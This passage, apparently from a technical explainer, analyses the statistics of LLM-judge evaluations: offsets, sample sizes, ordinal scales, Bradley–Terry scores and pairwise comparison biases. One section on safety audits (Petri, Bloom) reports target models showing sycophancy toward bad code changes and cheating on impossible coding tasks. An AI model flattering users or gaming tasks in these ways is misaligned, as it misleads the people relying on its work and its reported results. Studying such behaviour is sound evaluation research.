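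A constant offset in a judge's ratings cancels only if the same judge rates both models. An offset that depends on the style of the answer biases the comparison even with a single judge, because models write differently. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 level to any answer with headings. Model A uses headings in 80% of its answers and model B in 30%, so A gains 0.24 level on average and B gains 0.09. If B is really better by 0.1 level, A still comes out 0.05 ahead. Adding questions only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result. A preference for long answers biases the comparison in the same way. An offset that depends on topic cancels if both models answer the same questions, but not if they answer different ones or choose their own topics, as in story writing.

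Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector, found that some judges' strictness depended on phrasing. One metric, faithfulness, measures whether an answer claims only what its source supports. GPT-4o mini rated an answer unfaithful unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, even if the answer matched the reference answer exactly. Llama 3.3 70B also accepted links that a reader could infer. A model that often spells out what its source only implies would therefore score worse with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

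The rank correlation among the three judges that the researchers compared averaged only 0.55 for faithfulness. It would have been high if the judges had differed only by a constant offset.

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how changing the judge affects a whole ranking of models. Its benchmark has 800 financial questions that a model answers by looking up data with software tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the work of 13 models from 1 to 5 on six metrics, and a program calculated three other metrics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then repeated all the ratings. The table shows the average ratings of three models on two of the metrics.

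| Model | Relevance of tool use, Claude | Relevance of tool use, DeepSeek | Logical progression, Claude | Logical progression, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.14 | 4.29 | 4.51 | 4.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.60 | 3.82 | 3.21 | 2.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.41 | 3.71 | 1.47 | 1.51 |

The new judge raised Llama's relevance rating by 1.30 levels and Opus's by only 0.15, which cut the gap between them from 1.73 to 0.58. The overall ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.989), partly because the three calculated metrics were identical both times. But averaging only the six judged metrics also puts all 13 models in the same order under both judges.

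The models stayed in the same order because their scores were far apart. With Claude as the judge, their averages on the six metrics ranged from 1.3 to 3.6. Cao and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare models under a fixed judge. That is sensible for ranking the models, but the size of a gap, such as the one between Opus and Llama, can still depend heavily on which judge the developer chose.

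The same paper has a small study with human annotators. Three pairs of annotators, who didn't know which model they were rating, each scored one model's work, with ten items per metric. Here are their average ratings for the quality of the final answer:

| Model | First annotator | Second annotator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.20 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.90 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
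| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.80 |

In the study by Cao and colleagues, two annotators rated each of the three models, and no annotator rated more than one model. The ratings therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that every annotator ranked the models alike despite differences of up to 0.8 level. On one metric, Qwen would have appeared half a level better than GPT-5.4 if only GPT-5.4's second annotator and Qwen's first had rated them. On the other two metrics, the order of the models is the same whichever annotator is chosen from each pair. To check whether people agree on the ranking, each annotator would have to rate all three models.

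### How many questions a comparison needs

Scatter favours neither model, but it makes the measured gap uncertain. Suppose model A is truly 0.1 level better than model B, and each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 level. Both models answer the same $n$ questions, and a judge rates each answer once. The standard error of the gap is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

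where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. With 200 questions, the standard error is 0.08 and the 95% interval is about ±0.16, wider than the gap itself. A standard significance test would detect the gap only about 24% of the time. The worse model would come out ahead about 11% of the time.

Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. For a gap $\Delta$ and the usual 5% significance level, this takes

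$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

questions. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, the answer is about 1,000. A gap half as large would need four times as many.

The developer can also collect several ratings of each answer and average them. If the errors of any two raters on the same answer have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ ratings has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}$$

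The table shows how many questions the comparison then needs.

| Ratings per answer | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 335 | 670 |
| 10 | 100 | 550 |
| Unlimited | – | 500 |

If rating errors are independent, a developer can replace one rating on each of 1,000 questions with three ratings on each of 335, which reduces the number of questions but not the rating work. If the errors are correlated at 0.5, using three ratings per question takes twice as many ratings in total, and even an unlimited number of raters can't bring the number of questions below about 500. Adding questions is therefore usually better than adding ratings per question, unless the questions are expensive to write or the models take hours to answer them.

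LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are likely to be correlated, and reruns of one judge share even more mistakes. In MÖVE, where scores run from 0 to 1, one judge's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across runs. Across judges, the standard deviation was 0.10 to 0.22, partly because some judges were stricter overall. Rerunning a judge would reduce only the variation between runs, which is the smaller of the two.

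The calculation assumes that the levels are equally spaced, that the errors are equally large for both models, and that errors on different questions are unrelated. A hundred near-copies of one question would therefore count as a hundred questions, when they may be worth only a few. If the judge misreads a question and marks both models down for it, that error cancels, and the developer needs fewer questions than the formula gives.

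The least realistic assumption is that A is better by exactly 0.1 level on every question. A may be much better on some and worse on others. If the true gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, the comparison needs about 1,200 questions instead of 1,000 with one rating per answer, and about 530 instead of 335 with three independent ratings. More ratings per answer can't reduce this variation, because it isn't rating error.

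Leaderboards often rank models whose scores are too close to distinguish given the noise in the ratings. The overall scores of the 39 models in the MÖVE benchmark range from 0.43 to 0.70, so neighbouring models are about 0.007 apart on average. Dalerci and colleagues had the benchmark's judge, GPT-4o mini, score 200 sampled answers ten times for each metric. The 95% intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. That is comparable to the gaps between neighbouring models, so rerunning the judge could swap their ranks. The effect on the overall score should be somewhat smaller, because it also includes metrics that need no judge.

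The choice of questions added more uncertainty. For question answering, only two of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models had intervals that didn't overlap, and 15 models had intervals that overlapped the top model's. Requiring no overlap is stricter than necessary, because two intervals of equal width can overlap a little even when the gap between the models is statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question would also often give a narrower interval for the gap. Even so, Dalerci and colleagues are right to advise reading most of their rankings as broad tiers.

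### When an average of levels misleads

Suppose a scale has four levels, and one model's two answers are rated 3 and 3 while another model's are rated 1 and 4. The first model has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. But the levels on an ordinal scale only have an order, so the developer could just as well number the top level 8 instead of 4. The second model would then have the higher average, 4.5 to 3.

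Changing the numbers assigned to the levels can't always reverse a result. If one model's share of answers at or above each level is at least as large as the other's, its average can't be lower, as long as higher levels get higher numbers. In the example, the first model has more answers at level 3 or above but the second has more at level 4, so which average is higher depends on the spacing between the numbers. A developer can check for this by counting each model's answers at or above each level before relying on the averages.

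Researchers commonly average ordinal ratings, which treats the levels as equally spaced numbers. For *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed articles that mentioned Likert scales ("strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data assumed equal spacing. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this assumption can produce differences where none exist, hide real ones and even reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ordinal measures, such as the items on a long checklist, doesn't solve the problem.

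They recommend *ordinal regression*, which uses the threshold picture of rating described earlier. It estimates from the data where the thresholds lie and how far each model's answers are from them. It then compares the models on the underlying line of quality, without assuming that the levels are equally wide. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on fitting these regressions with free software. The method still makes assumptions, mainly about the shape and spread of quality along the line.

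Rating levels also make models harder to tell apart when many answers are near the top of the scale. Suppose a rater's impressions vary around the true quality with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the rater reports the nearest level from 1 to 5. Models with a true quality of 3.0 and 3.5 get average ratings of 3.00 and 3.49. Two better models, at 5.0 and 5.5, get 4.70 and 4.89, so the half-level gap shrinks to 0.19. Their ratings also vary less, because most of them are 5s. This partly makes up for the smaller gap, but detecting it still takes about 90 questions instead of 45.

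Crowding can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose impressions of model A's answers average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and impressions of model B's average 4.7 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The average ratings are 4.48 for A and 4.25 for B, because B's best answers can't get more than a 5 but its worst ones still pull the average down. An ordinal regression that assumes equal spreads would also favour A, so the developer has to let the spreads differ to recover the order of the impressions. Even then, whether B is the better model depends on whether users benefit from quality beyond the top level.

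A judge's constant offset also may not fully cancel when scores crowd at the top of the scale. If a lenient judge raises every impression by one level, answers that deserved a 4 and answers that deserved a 5 both get a 5. In an extreme case, nearly all the models reach the top and their order is mostly noise. For example, most models score close to 1 on MÖVE's metric for the share of each answer written in German. Dalerci and colleagues left this metric out of a test of how much rankings depend on the prompt, because small amounts of noise could reorder the tied models. Harder questions, or a top level that fewer answers reach, would spread such models out again.

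### Verdicts that don't follow the criteria

A ranking can look precise even when the judgments behind it don't follow the rubric. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. An LLM judge compares each model's answer with the answer of a fixed baseline model. In this study, the judge gave a score from 1 to 5 on each of correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict on the same scale.

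Feuer and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the overall verdict from the five criterion scores. They also tried adding squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined the criteria in a more complicated way, but this explained only two to four percentage points more of the variation in verdicts. The table gives the share that neither version explained.

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
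|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

Some of the unexplained variation comes from sources other than noise. The prompt told the judge to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject of the query, so safety may count for a lot in a medical question and little in a programming one. The regression uses the same weights for every query, so it can't explain the variation these sensible adjustments cause. The software also recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract a score, which weakens the connection further. Still, adjusted weights seem unlikely to account for 90% of the variation. A developer who reads DeepSeek's criterion scores to find out why a model lost would learn very little.

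Another problem was that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. A good model may be better at several things at once, but conciseness and completeness should sometimes conflict. The judges probably let one general impression determine all five scores, the halo effect described earlier. When Feuer and colleagues asked about some criteria separately, the scores changed a lot but the order of the models stayed much the same, so scoring everything in one call wasn't the main cause of the high correlations.

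Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into wins and losses, counts strong preferences three times, and uses the Bradley–Terry model to calculate one score per LLM, similar to a chess Elo rating. After this conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the overall scores. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the judgments. Someone who sees only the final ranking can't tell how poorly the verdicts followed the rubric.

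But any averaging would produce part of the jump to 99.8%. Over 500 queries, the random error in a model's average is about 22 times smaller than the error in a single verdict, so averages can follow a clear pattern when single verdicts don't. This is a good reason to trust a ranking more than the individual verdicts behind it. However, averaging doesn't remove a judge's consistent preference for a certain style, and a ranking skewed by that preference looks just as stable.

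All four judges are old, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was already outdated when the study was done. Current judges may follow a rubric much better, and the wide range in the table shows how much the results depend on the judge. The scores are also relative to the baseline model's answers, so the results may not apply to judges that rate each answer on its own. With a weak baseline, most models would win nearly every comparison, and their scores would cluster near the top.

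### Numeric scores in audits for misaligned behaviour

Safety researchers use numeric ratings to look for behaviour such as deception, flattery or cheating on tasks. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic developed, an auditor language model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the software tools while the target model responds. A judge then reads the transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

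In its safety report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as a "slight regression" in overall misaligned behaviour on its automated audit. As with any other rating, whether such a small difference is real depends on the number of transcripts and how much the scores vary.

The auditor also adds variation. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran 20 Petri audits for each combination of auditor, target, behaviour and background material. One behaviour was sycophancy, here meaning that the target supported a bad code change under pressure from the user. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 5.7 for sycophancy and Grok 4.5 averaged 3.4. When the auditor could also consult a real codebase, DeepSeek averaged 4.1 and Grok averaged 5.0. DeepSeek looked clearly worse without the codebase and slightly better with it, although the gap with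 the codebase is within the uncertainty.

Some of the scores were also crowded at the bottom of the scale. On impossible coding tasks, giving the codebase to Grok 4.5 as the auditor lowered the average cheating score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, both targets averaged about 1.7 without it, so the scores had little room to fall. Slater and colleagues used ordinal regression, which doesn't assume that the steps between scores are equal but can't recover differences between cases that received the same score.

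One study averaged the scores of three judges, whose alpha was between 0.63 and 0.75 depending on the behaviour, and collected no human ratings. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) also compared its judge with another model. Its judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored sentence completions from 0 to 10 for alignment, and its scores on 100 completions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with those of GPT-4.1 mini.

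Bloom, an Anthropic tool that generates many scenarios for one behaviour and scores each transcript from 1 to 10, has been validated more directly. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compares the researchers' own scores for 40 transcripts, covering 12 behaviours, with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 0.9. The researchers had also refined the judge's prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both models do better than the other nine.

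Gupta and colleagues also tested whether Bloom as a whole could detect a known difference. They instructed models to show ten unusual traits and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine traits. The tenth was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. These were large, deliberate differences, so the test doesn't establish that Bloom can rank two ordinary models with similar behaviour.

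Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or higher. Opus agreed with the human labels best at the two ends of the scale, which suits this use, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient around 7. Judges do differ in strictness. When Apollo Research (2026) had 16 models score the severity of coding agents' failures from 1 to 10, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to be severe and the Claude models more conservative.

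When models are compared by the share of transcripts that score at or above a cut-off, even a constant offset in the judge's scores does not cancel. Suppose the cut-off is 7 and higher scores are worse. 10% of model A's transcripts deserve a 7 or higher and another 10% deserve a 6, while 15% of model B's deserve a 7 or higher and none deserve a 6. An accurate judge reports 10% for A and 15% for B. A judge that scores every transcript one point too high reports 20% for A and 15% for B, which makes A appear to be the worse model.

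## Are pairwise comparisons more reliable than ratings?

A rater who compares two answers doesn't have to decide where one rating level ends and the next begins. Human annotators may shift these thresholds over hundreds of answers. An LLM judge usually rates each answer in a separate call, so it carries nothing over from earlier answers, but it has to work out the thresholds from the prompt each time.

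Comparing two answers to the same problem also makes it easier to account for what the problem requires. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) presents ProofRank, a benchmark that compares correct proofs by 13 language models. One of its criteria is computational ease, or how well a proof avoids heavy calculation. Some problems have a short conceptual solution, while others need long calculations. To rate a calculation-heavy proof on its own, a judge has to guess how much of the calculation was avoidable. With two proofs of the same result, the judge only has to see which one uses less calculation.

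Subtracting two separate ratings also cancels the problem's demands, unless the ratings crowd at one end of the scale. But subtraction adds noise. If each rating has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{rating}}$, the error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, derive from this the condition under which comparisons order two answers more accurately:

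$$\sigma_{\text{comparison}} < \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{rating}}$$

A direct comparison can therefore be somewhat noisier than a single rating and still be the better method.

Pairwise comparison doesn't help much when raters disagree about what the quality is. ProofRank's annotators compared proofs in pairs, and their agreement was above 80% for computational ease and cognitive simplicity but only 58% for conciseness. Different proofs were wordy in different ways, and the annotators' verdicts depended on which redundant parts they noticed.

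### From wins to scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns a table of wins into one score per model. If model $i$ has score $\beta_i$ and model $j$ has score $\beta_j$, the probability that $i$ wins a comparison is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three models 30 times, without ties.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
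|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Model B | 10 | – | 20 | 30 |
| Model C | 6 | 10 | – | 16 |

A beat B twice as often as it lost, so their scores differ by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. B has the same lead over C. The model then predicts that A beats C four times as often as it loses, or 24 times out of 30, which matches the table. If we set C's score to 0, B gets 0.69 and A gets 1.39.

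Real tables rarely fit this neatly, so a program looks for the scores that make the observed results most probable. With those scores, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Developers usually count a tie as half a win for each side.

Only differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to all three would leave every probability the same. Developers also choose the units, so a two-to-one advantage is worth 120 points on the Elo scale used in chess but 277 points on ProofRank's scale, which multiplies $\beta$ by 400. On cognitive simplicity, 242 points separate the highest and lowest of ProofRank's 13 models, so the top model should win about 65% of comparisons with the bottom one. The same gap on the Elo scale would correspond to 80%.

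The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single score, so it can't represent a *cycle*, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If each of these results were 20 to 10, all three competitors would get the same score and the model would predict an even contest for every pair. A judge can produce a cycle by paying attention to different qualities in different pairs. A group of raters can also produce one, even if each rater is consistent. If three raters rank the competitors A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

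*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) lists such contradictions among the known weaknesses of comparisons, citing earlier work by Xu and colleagues. Cycles also arise by chance. If three answers are equally good and the judge picks each winner at random, the results will form a cycle a quarter of the time. A developer should therefore check that a cycle persists over many comparisons before concluding that the judge has no consistent standard. One rater's ratings can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

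### How ties lower a scale's measured agreement

Before adopting comparisons, Petrov and colleagues had a judge rate each proof from 0 to 10 under a rubric. The ratings agreed with human preferences about 66% of the time, compared with 82% to 85% for comparisons. The researchers attribute the lower agreement to edge cases and to background knowledge the judge lacked. Tied ratings could also have caused much of the gap.

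To test ratings against human preferences, a developer checks whether the preferred proof got the higher level. When both proofs get the same level, the usual practice is to give half credit. If the ratings tie a share $t$ of the pairs and order a share $a$ of the others correctly, the agreement is

$$(1 - t)\,a + \frac{t}{2}$$

If a judge gives both items the same level in half of all pairs and orders 85% of the other pairs correctly, its accuracy is 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 50% = 67.5%, with ties counted as 50% correct. This is close to ProofRank's result for ratings, even though the judge is right in 85% of the pairs where its ratings differ.

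This example is only an illustration, since Petrov and colleagues report agreement but not the share of tied pairs. Their figures therefore don't show how much ties contributed to the gap. If the ratings had been as accurate on untied pairs as the comparisons were overall, ties on 48% of pairs would explain the whole gap for computational ease, and ties on 54% would explain it for cognitive simplicity. Shares of about this size are possible even with 11 levels. For example, a judge that gives 60% of proofs one level, 30% another and 10% a third will tie 46% of randomly chosen pairs.

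Even then, the ratings wouldn't be as good as the comparisons. The tied pairs are probably the closest ones, so the untied pairs should be easier to order. It's clearer to report the share of ties and the accuracy on untied pairs separately. Weighting the levels by the judge's probabilities, as described earlier, would also break most of the ties.

LLM judges seem to avoid ties in pairwise comparisons, even when a tie is correct. Tripathi and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that both followed all the formatting instructions in a prompt and differed only in style, then asked four LLM judges to assess only the formatting. When the judges rated the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers, they chose a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt offered that option.

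### Evidence from essays and creative writing

*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) tested comparisons on two collections of human-scored student essays, ASAP (by American school students) and TOEFL11 (by people learning English). It had an LLM judge compare 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, each in both orders, and converted the verdicts into scores. The table gives the average quadratic-weighted kappa with the human scores.

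| Judge | ASAP, direct ratings | ASAP, LCES | TOEFL11, direct ratings | TOEFL11, LCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

LCES did much better than direct ratings with every judge. The choice of judge also mattered less with LCES, since even the smallest model came close to GPT-4o. But direct ratings were a weak baseline. A more elaborate rating method, which scores several traits separately and combines them, averaged 0.53 on TOEFL11 with GPT-4o and 0.59 with Mistral 7B, and it beat LCES when Mistral 7B was the judge.

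Part of the gain comes from the model that turns comparisons into scores. LCES replaces the Bradley–Terry model with RankNet, a small neural network that also receives a numerical summary of each essay's text. RankNet can therefore learn which features are associated with winning and use them to score essays with few comparisons. In a test with GPT-4o as the judge, it did better than Bradley–Terry at every number of comparisons from 50 to 10,000.

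LCES also stretches its scores so that the worst essay gets the lowest level and the best gets the highest. This can remove offset and compression, both of which lower kappa. The direct ratings apparently had no such correction, so some of the difference may come from calibration.

Zhao and colleagues report an even larger advantage for comparisons. Their system, Elo-Evolve, trains a language model by having it compete with other models while a judge picks the winners. To justify using comparisons, they had Qwen3-14B judge 1,086 pieces of creative writing that experts had already scored from 1 to 5. Qwen3-14B rated the texts and also compared pairs of them, and the researchers conclude that ordering texts by their ratings is 4.5 times as noisy as comparing them directly.

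The figure comes from dividing 35.65, the noise of the ratings, by 7.85, the noise of the comparisons. The rating noise is this large because the judge's ratings barely followed the experts' scores. They rose by only 0.028 for each level the experts added, and the calculation divides by that slope:

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.707}{0.028} \approx 35.7$$

Here 0.707 is the standard deviation of the ratings around the fitted line. A slope of 0.056 would have halved the result. The experts' scores explained only 0.3% of the variation in the ratings, and with 1,086 texts this isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. If the true slope were zero, the ratio would be infinite.

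The comparisons were not good either. The table shows how often the judge chose the text that the experts had scored higher.

| Gap between the experts' scores | Pairs | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 288 | 55.1% |
| 2 levels | 209 | 63.5% |
| 3 levels | 125 | 64.4% |
| 4 levels | 53 | 56.2% |

If the noise were 7.85 for every pair, the judge should have been right about 70% of the time when the gap was four levels. It was right 56.2% of the time, hardly more often than for a gap of one, though 53 pairs are too few to be sure. If the noise were 25.53, as estimated from those pairs, the advantage of comparisons would shrink from 4.5-fold to 1.4-fold. For a gap of one level, the 4.5-fold reduction in noise raises accuracy only from 51% to about 55%. In this experiment, the judge couldn't rate creative writing and could compare it only a little better than by guessing.

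### When direct ratings did as well or better

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that the result depends on how a developer reads the ratings. They took three sets of political texts that people had compared in pairs, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to turn those verdicts into scores. Several language models rated the same texts from 1 to 9 and compared them in pairs. The table gives the rank correlation with the human scores for Qwen 2.5 72B, prompted with five examples.

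| Quality | Comparisons | Ratings, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration in survey answers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negativity of campaign advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding in congressional hearings | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The ratings did better on all three, although the human scores came from comparisons, which might have favoured the pairwise method. The ratings also cost much less, since the pairwise method used each text in about 20 to 38 comparisons on average. For the advertisements, the same model's ratings without examples had a correlation of 0.91 with the human scores, compared with 0.85 for ratings by human experts.

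That result depended on probability weighting. When the researchers used only the digit that each model wrote, comparisons were better overall. Models tended to concentrate their ratings on a few digits, and Llama 3.3 70B rated most of the advertisements either 1 or 8. Weighting spreads such ratings out unless the model is almost certain of its digit, as Llama 3.3 70B often was. Many commercial models don't provide all the probabilities that weighting requires, so developers who use those models may still be better off with comparisons.

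Comparisons also did better when the distances between texts mattered. With Qwen 2.5 72B, their typical error was smaller than that of ratings for fear (0.16 against 0.20) and grandstanding (0.19 against 0.29), although the ratings ordered the texts more accurately.

Comparing does seem to help human annotators. Licht and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Carlson and Montgomery, the source of two of the three sets, in which scores from crowd workers' comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. Language models didn't show the same gain. This may be because comparing helps people mainly by removing the need to keep a threshold steady, while a language model's probabilities already contain the finer distinctions that a single-digit rating leaves out.

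Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, advise software developers to prefer individual ratings to pairwise comparisons with current methods. Two people scored 450 answers to programming tasks, and LLM judges then rated the answers and compared them in pairs. For translations of code from one programming language to another, the best method's ratings correlated at 0.81 with the human scores. In pairwise comparisons, the best method chose the right verdict (first, second or tie) 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

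These two figures measure different things, so they can't show which method is better. To compare the methods, the researchers would have had to convert the ratings into verdicts on the same pairs. The correct verdicts also came from human ratings, with scores less than half a point apart counted as a tie. This probably favours judges that give ratings.

The paper claims that the more accurate judges usually changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. It reports that G-Eval with GPT-4o was 64.7% accurate on code translation but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 17.3% of pairs. These figures can't both be right. At most one of two conflicting verdicts on a pair is correct, so accuracy over both orders can't exceed (100 + 17.3)/2, or 58.7%.

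The researchers may have counted how often a judge chose the same *position* instead of the same answer. That would explain why Llama 2 got one of the highest agreement figures, 78.7%, even though its accuracy was close to guessing, because a judge that nearly always picks the same position would get a high figure. If so, the low figures for the better judges would mean that position seldom determined their choices.

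### Order and style

The essay study has firmer figures on order effects. Shibata and Miyamura swapped the two essays in every pair and counted how often the judge's verdict changed. GPT-4o's verdict changed for 10.4% of pairs on ASAP and 17.0% on TOEFL11, while Mistral 7B's changed for 42.8% and 51.4%. Some of these changes may be random variation that would also appear if the judge repeated a comparison in the same order.

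LCES compares each pair of essays in both orders and counts the pair as a tie if the two verdicts conflict. This correction changed the average kappa by no more than 0.03 with any judge. Order effects may do little harm to final scores if each essay comes first about as often as second, but they can still make a single verdict wrong.

ProofRank uses a cheaper correction. It shows each pair in one randomly chosen order and adds a term $\gamma$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

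$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_a - \beta_b + \gamma)}}$$

Here $a$ is the model whose proof comes first. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the two models are equally good, $a$ wins 62% of the time. The program estimates $\gamma$ along with the scores, so the advantage of coming first doesn't count as quality. The formula assumes that this advantage is the same for every pair.

Swapping the order of two answers can't correct a judge's preference for a certain style, because each answer keeps its style in either position. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that comparing answers makes LLM judges more likely to favour superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone. Tripathi and colleagues measured this effect on MT-Bench. A judge first chose between two answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier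 or more flattering, and the judge decided again. Averaged over four judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers directly and 9% when they rated them separately. Larger models were no less likely to flip, and Llama 3.3 70B did so more often than the 3B version.

Tone may not affect a judge's rating of a single answer, but it can be the most obvious difference between two similar answers. Some of the flips may have been correct, because o3-mini could have improved the older models' answers while rewriting them. Ratings may also have been more stable partly because they are less sensitive to all differences, including real differences in quality. All four judges are old, and newer ones might be less influenced by style. If they aren't, a model that usually writes assertively has an advantage in every comparison.

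Jeong and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of both ratings and pairwise comparisons by having the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing the two. This improved comparisons on a test designed to mislead judges, and it did better than ratings on MT-Bench.

### What comparisons cost

Rating the answers of $n$ models takes $n$ judgments per problem. Comparing every pair of answers takes $n(n-1)/2$, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

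| Models | Ratings per problem | Comparisons per problem | Comparisons in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 13 | 13 | 78 | 156 |
| 39 | 39 | 741 | 1,482 |

Rating one proof from each of 13 models on ProofRank's 382 problems would take 4,966 ratings. Comparing every pair of proofs for the same problem would take 29,796 comparisons, even showing each pair in only one order. ProofRank needs fewer because it compares two proofs only when both are correct. Each comparison also takes more compute than a rating because the prompt includes two answers.

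A developer can score LLMs without comparing most of the pairs. A Bradley–Terry model only needs a chain of comparisons that connects every LLM with every other, and 12 comparisons are enough to connect 13 LLMs. One way to connect them is to compare each LLM with a fixed baseline, as Arena-Hard Auto does. But scores from so few comparisons are noisy.

Closely matched pairs are the most informative. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one side wins. An even matchup therefore gives almost three times as much information as one that the stronger side wins 90% of the time. A developer can start with random pairs and then mostly compare models with similar scores.

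Pairwise designs can use a small fraction of the possible pairs. In the campaign advertisement data that Licht and colleagues used, people compared 9,489 pairs, about 2% of all possible pairs among 935 texts. When the researchers doubled the number of pairs that a language model compared in the immigration set, the model's accuracy hardly changed. In the studies of exam difficulty, most models got nearly all the benefit from 10 to 15 comparisons per question.

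A developer can also use comparisons to train a model that scores one text at a time. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on human comparisons. For scoring grandstanding, 500 pairs were enough to match the best prompted model, with rank correlations of 0.67 for DeBERTa and 0.66 for the prompted model. Shibata and Miyamura trained RankNet on comparisons among 90% of the essays and had it score the other 10% individually. Its kappas, 0.63 on ASAP and 0.64 on TOEFL11, were almost the same as those obtained with comparisons.

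### Decisions that still need levels

Comparisons show which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough. If every model became twice as wordy, their Bradley–Terry scores for conciseness could stay exactly the same. In ProofRank, DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 1,800 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on conciseness, which means that it wins nearly every comparison, but the gap doesn't show how wordy Gemini's proofs are. To measure that, Petrov and colleagues had a model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its logic. Gemini's proofs averaged 3.5 times the necessary length, and DeepSeek's averaged 1.4 times.

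Stretching the scores to fit a rubric doesn't create an absolute standard. Suppose 20 essays all deserve a 4, 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 6. LCES would still give the worst of them a 1. Shibata and Miyamura acknowledge this problem, which affects the essays' scores but not their ranking.

Scores from comparisons within each problem also can't show whether an answer to one problem is better than an answer to another. A judge can compare answers to different problems, but then the problems' different demands affect the comparison. If a geometry proof contains more calculation than an algebra proof, the judge again has to decide how much of the calculation each problem required.

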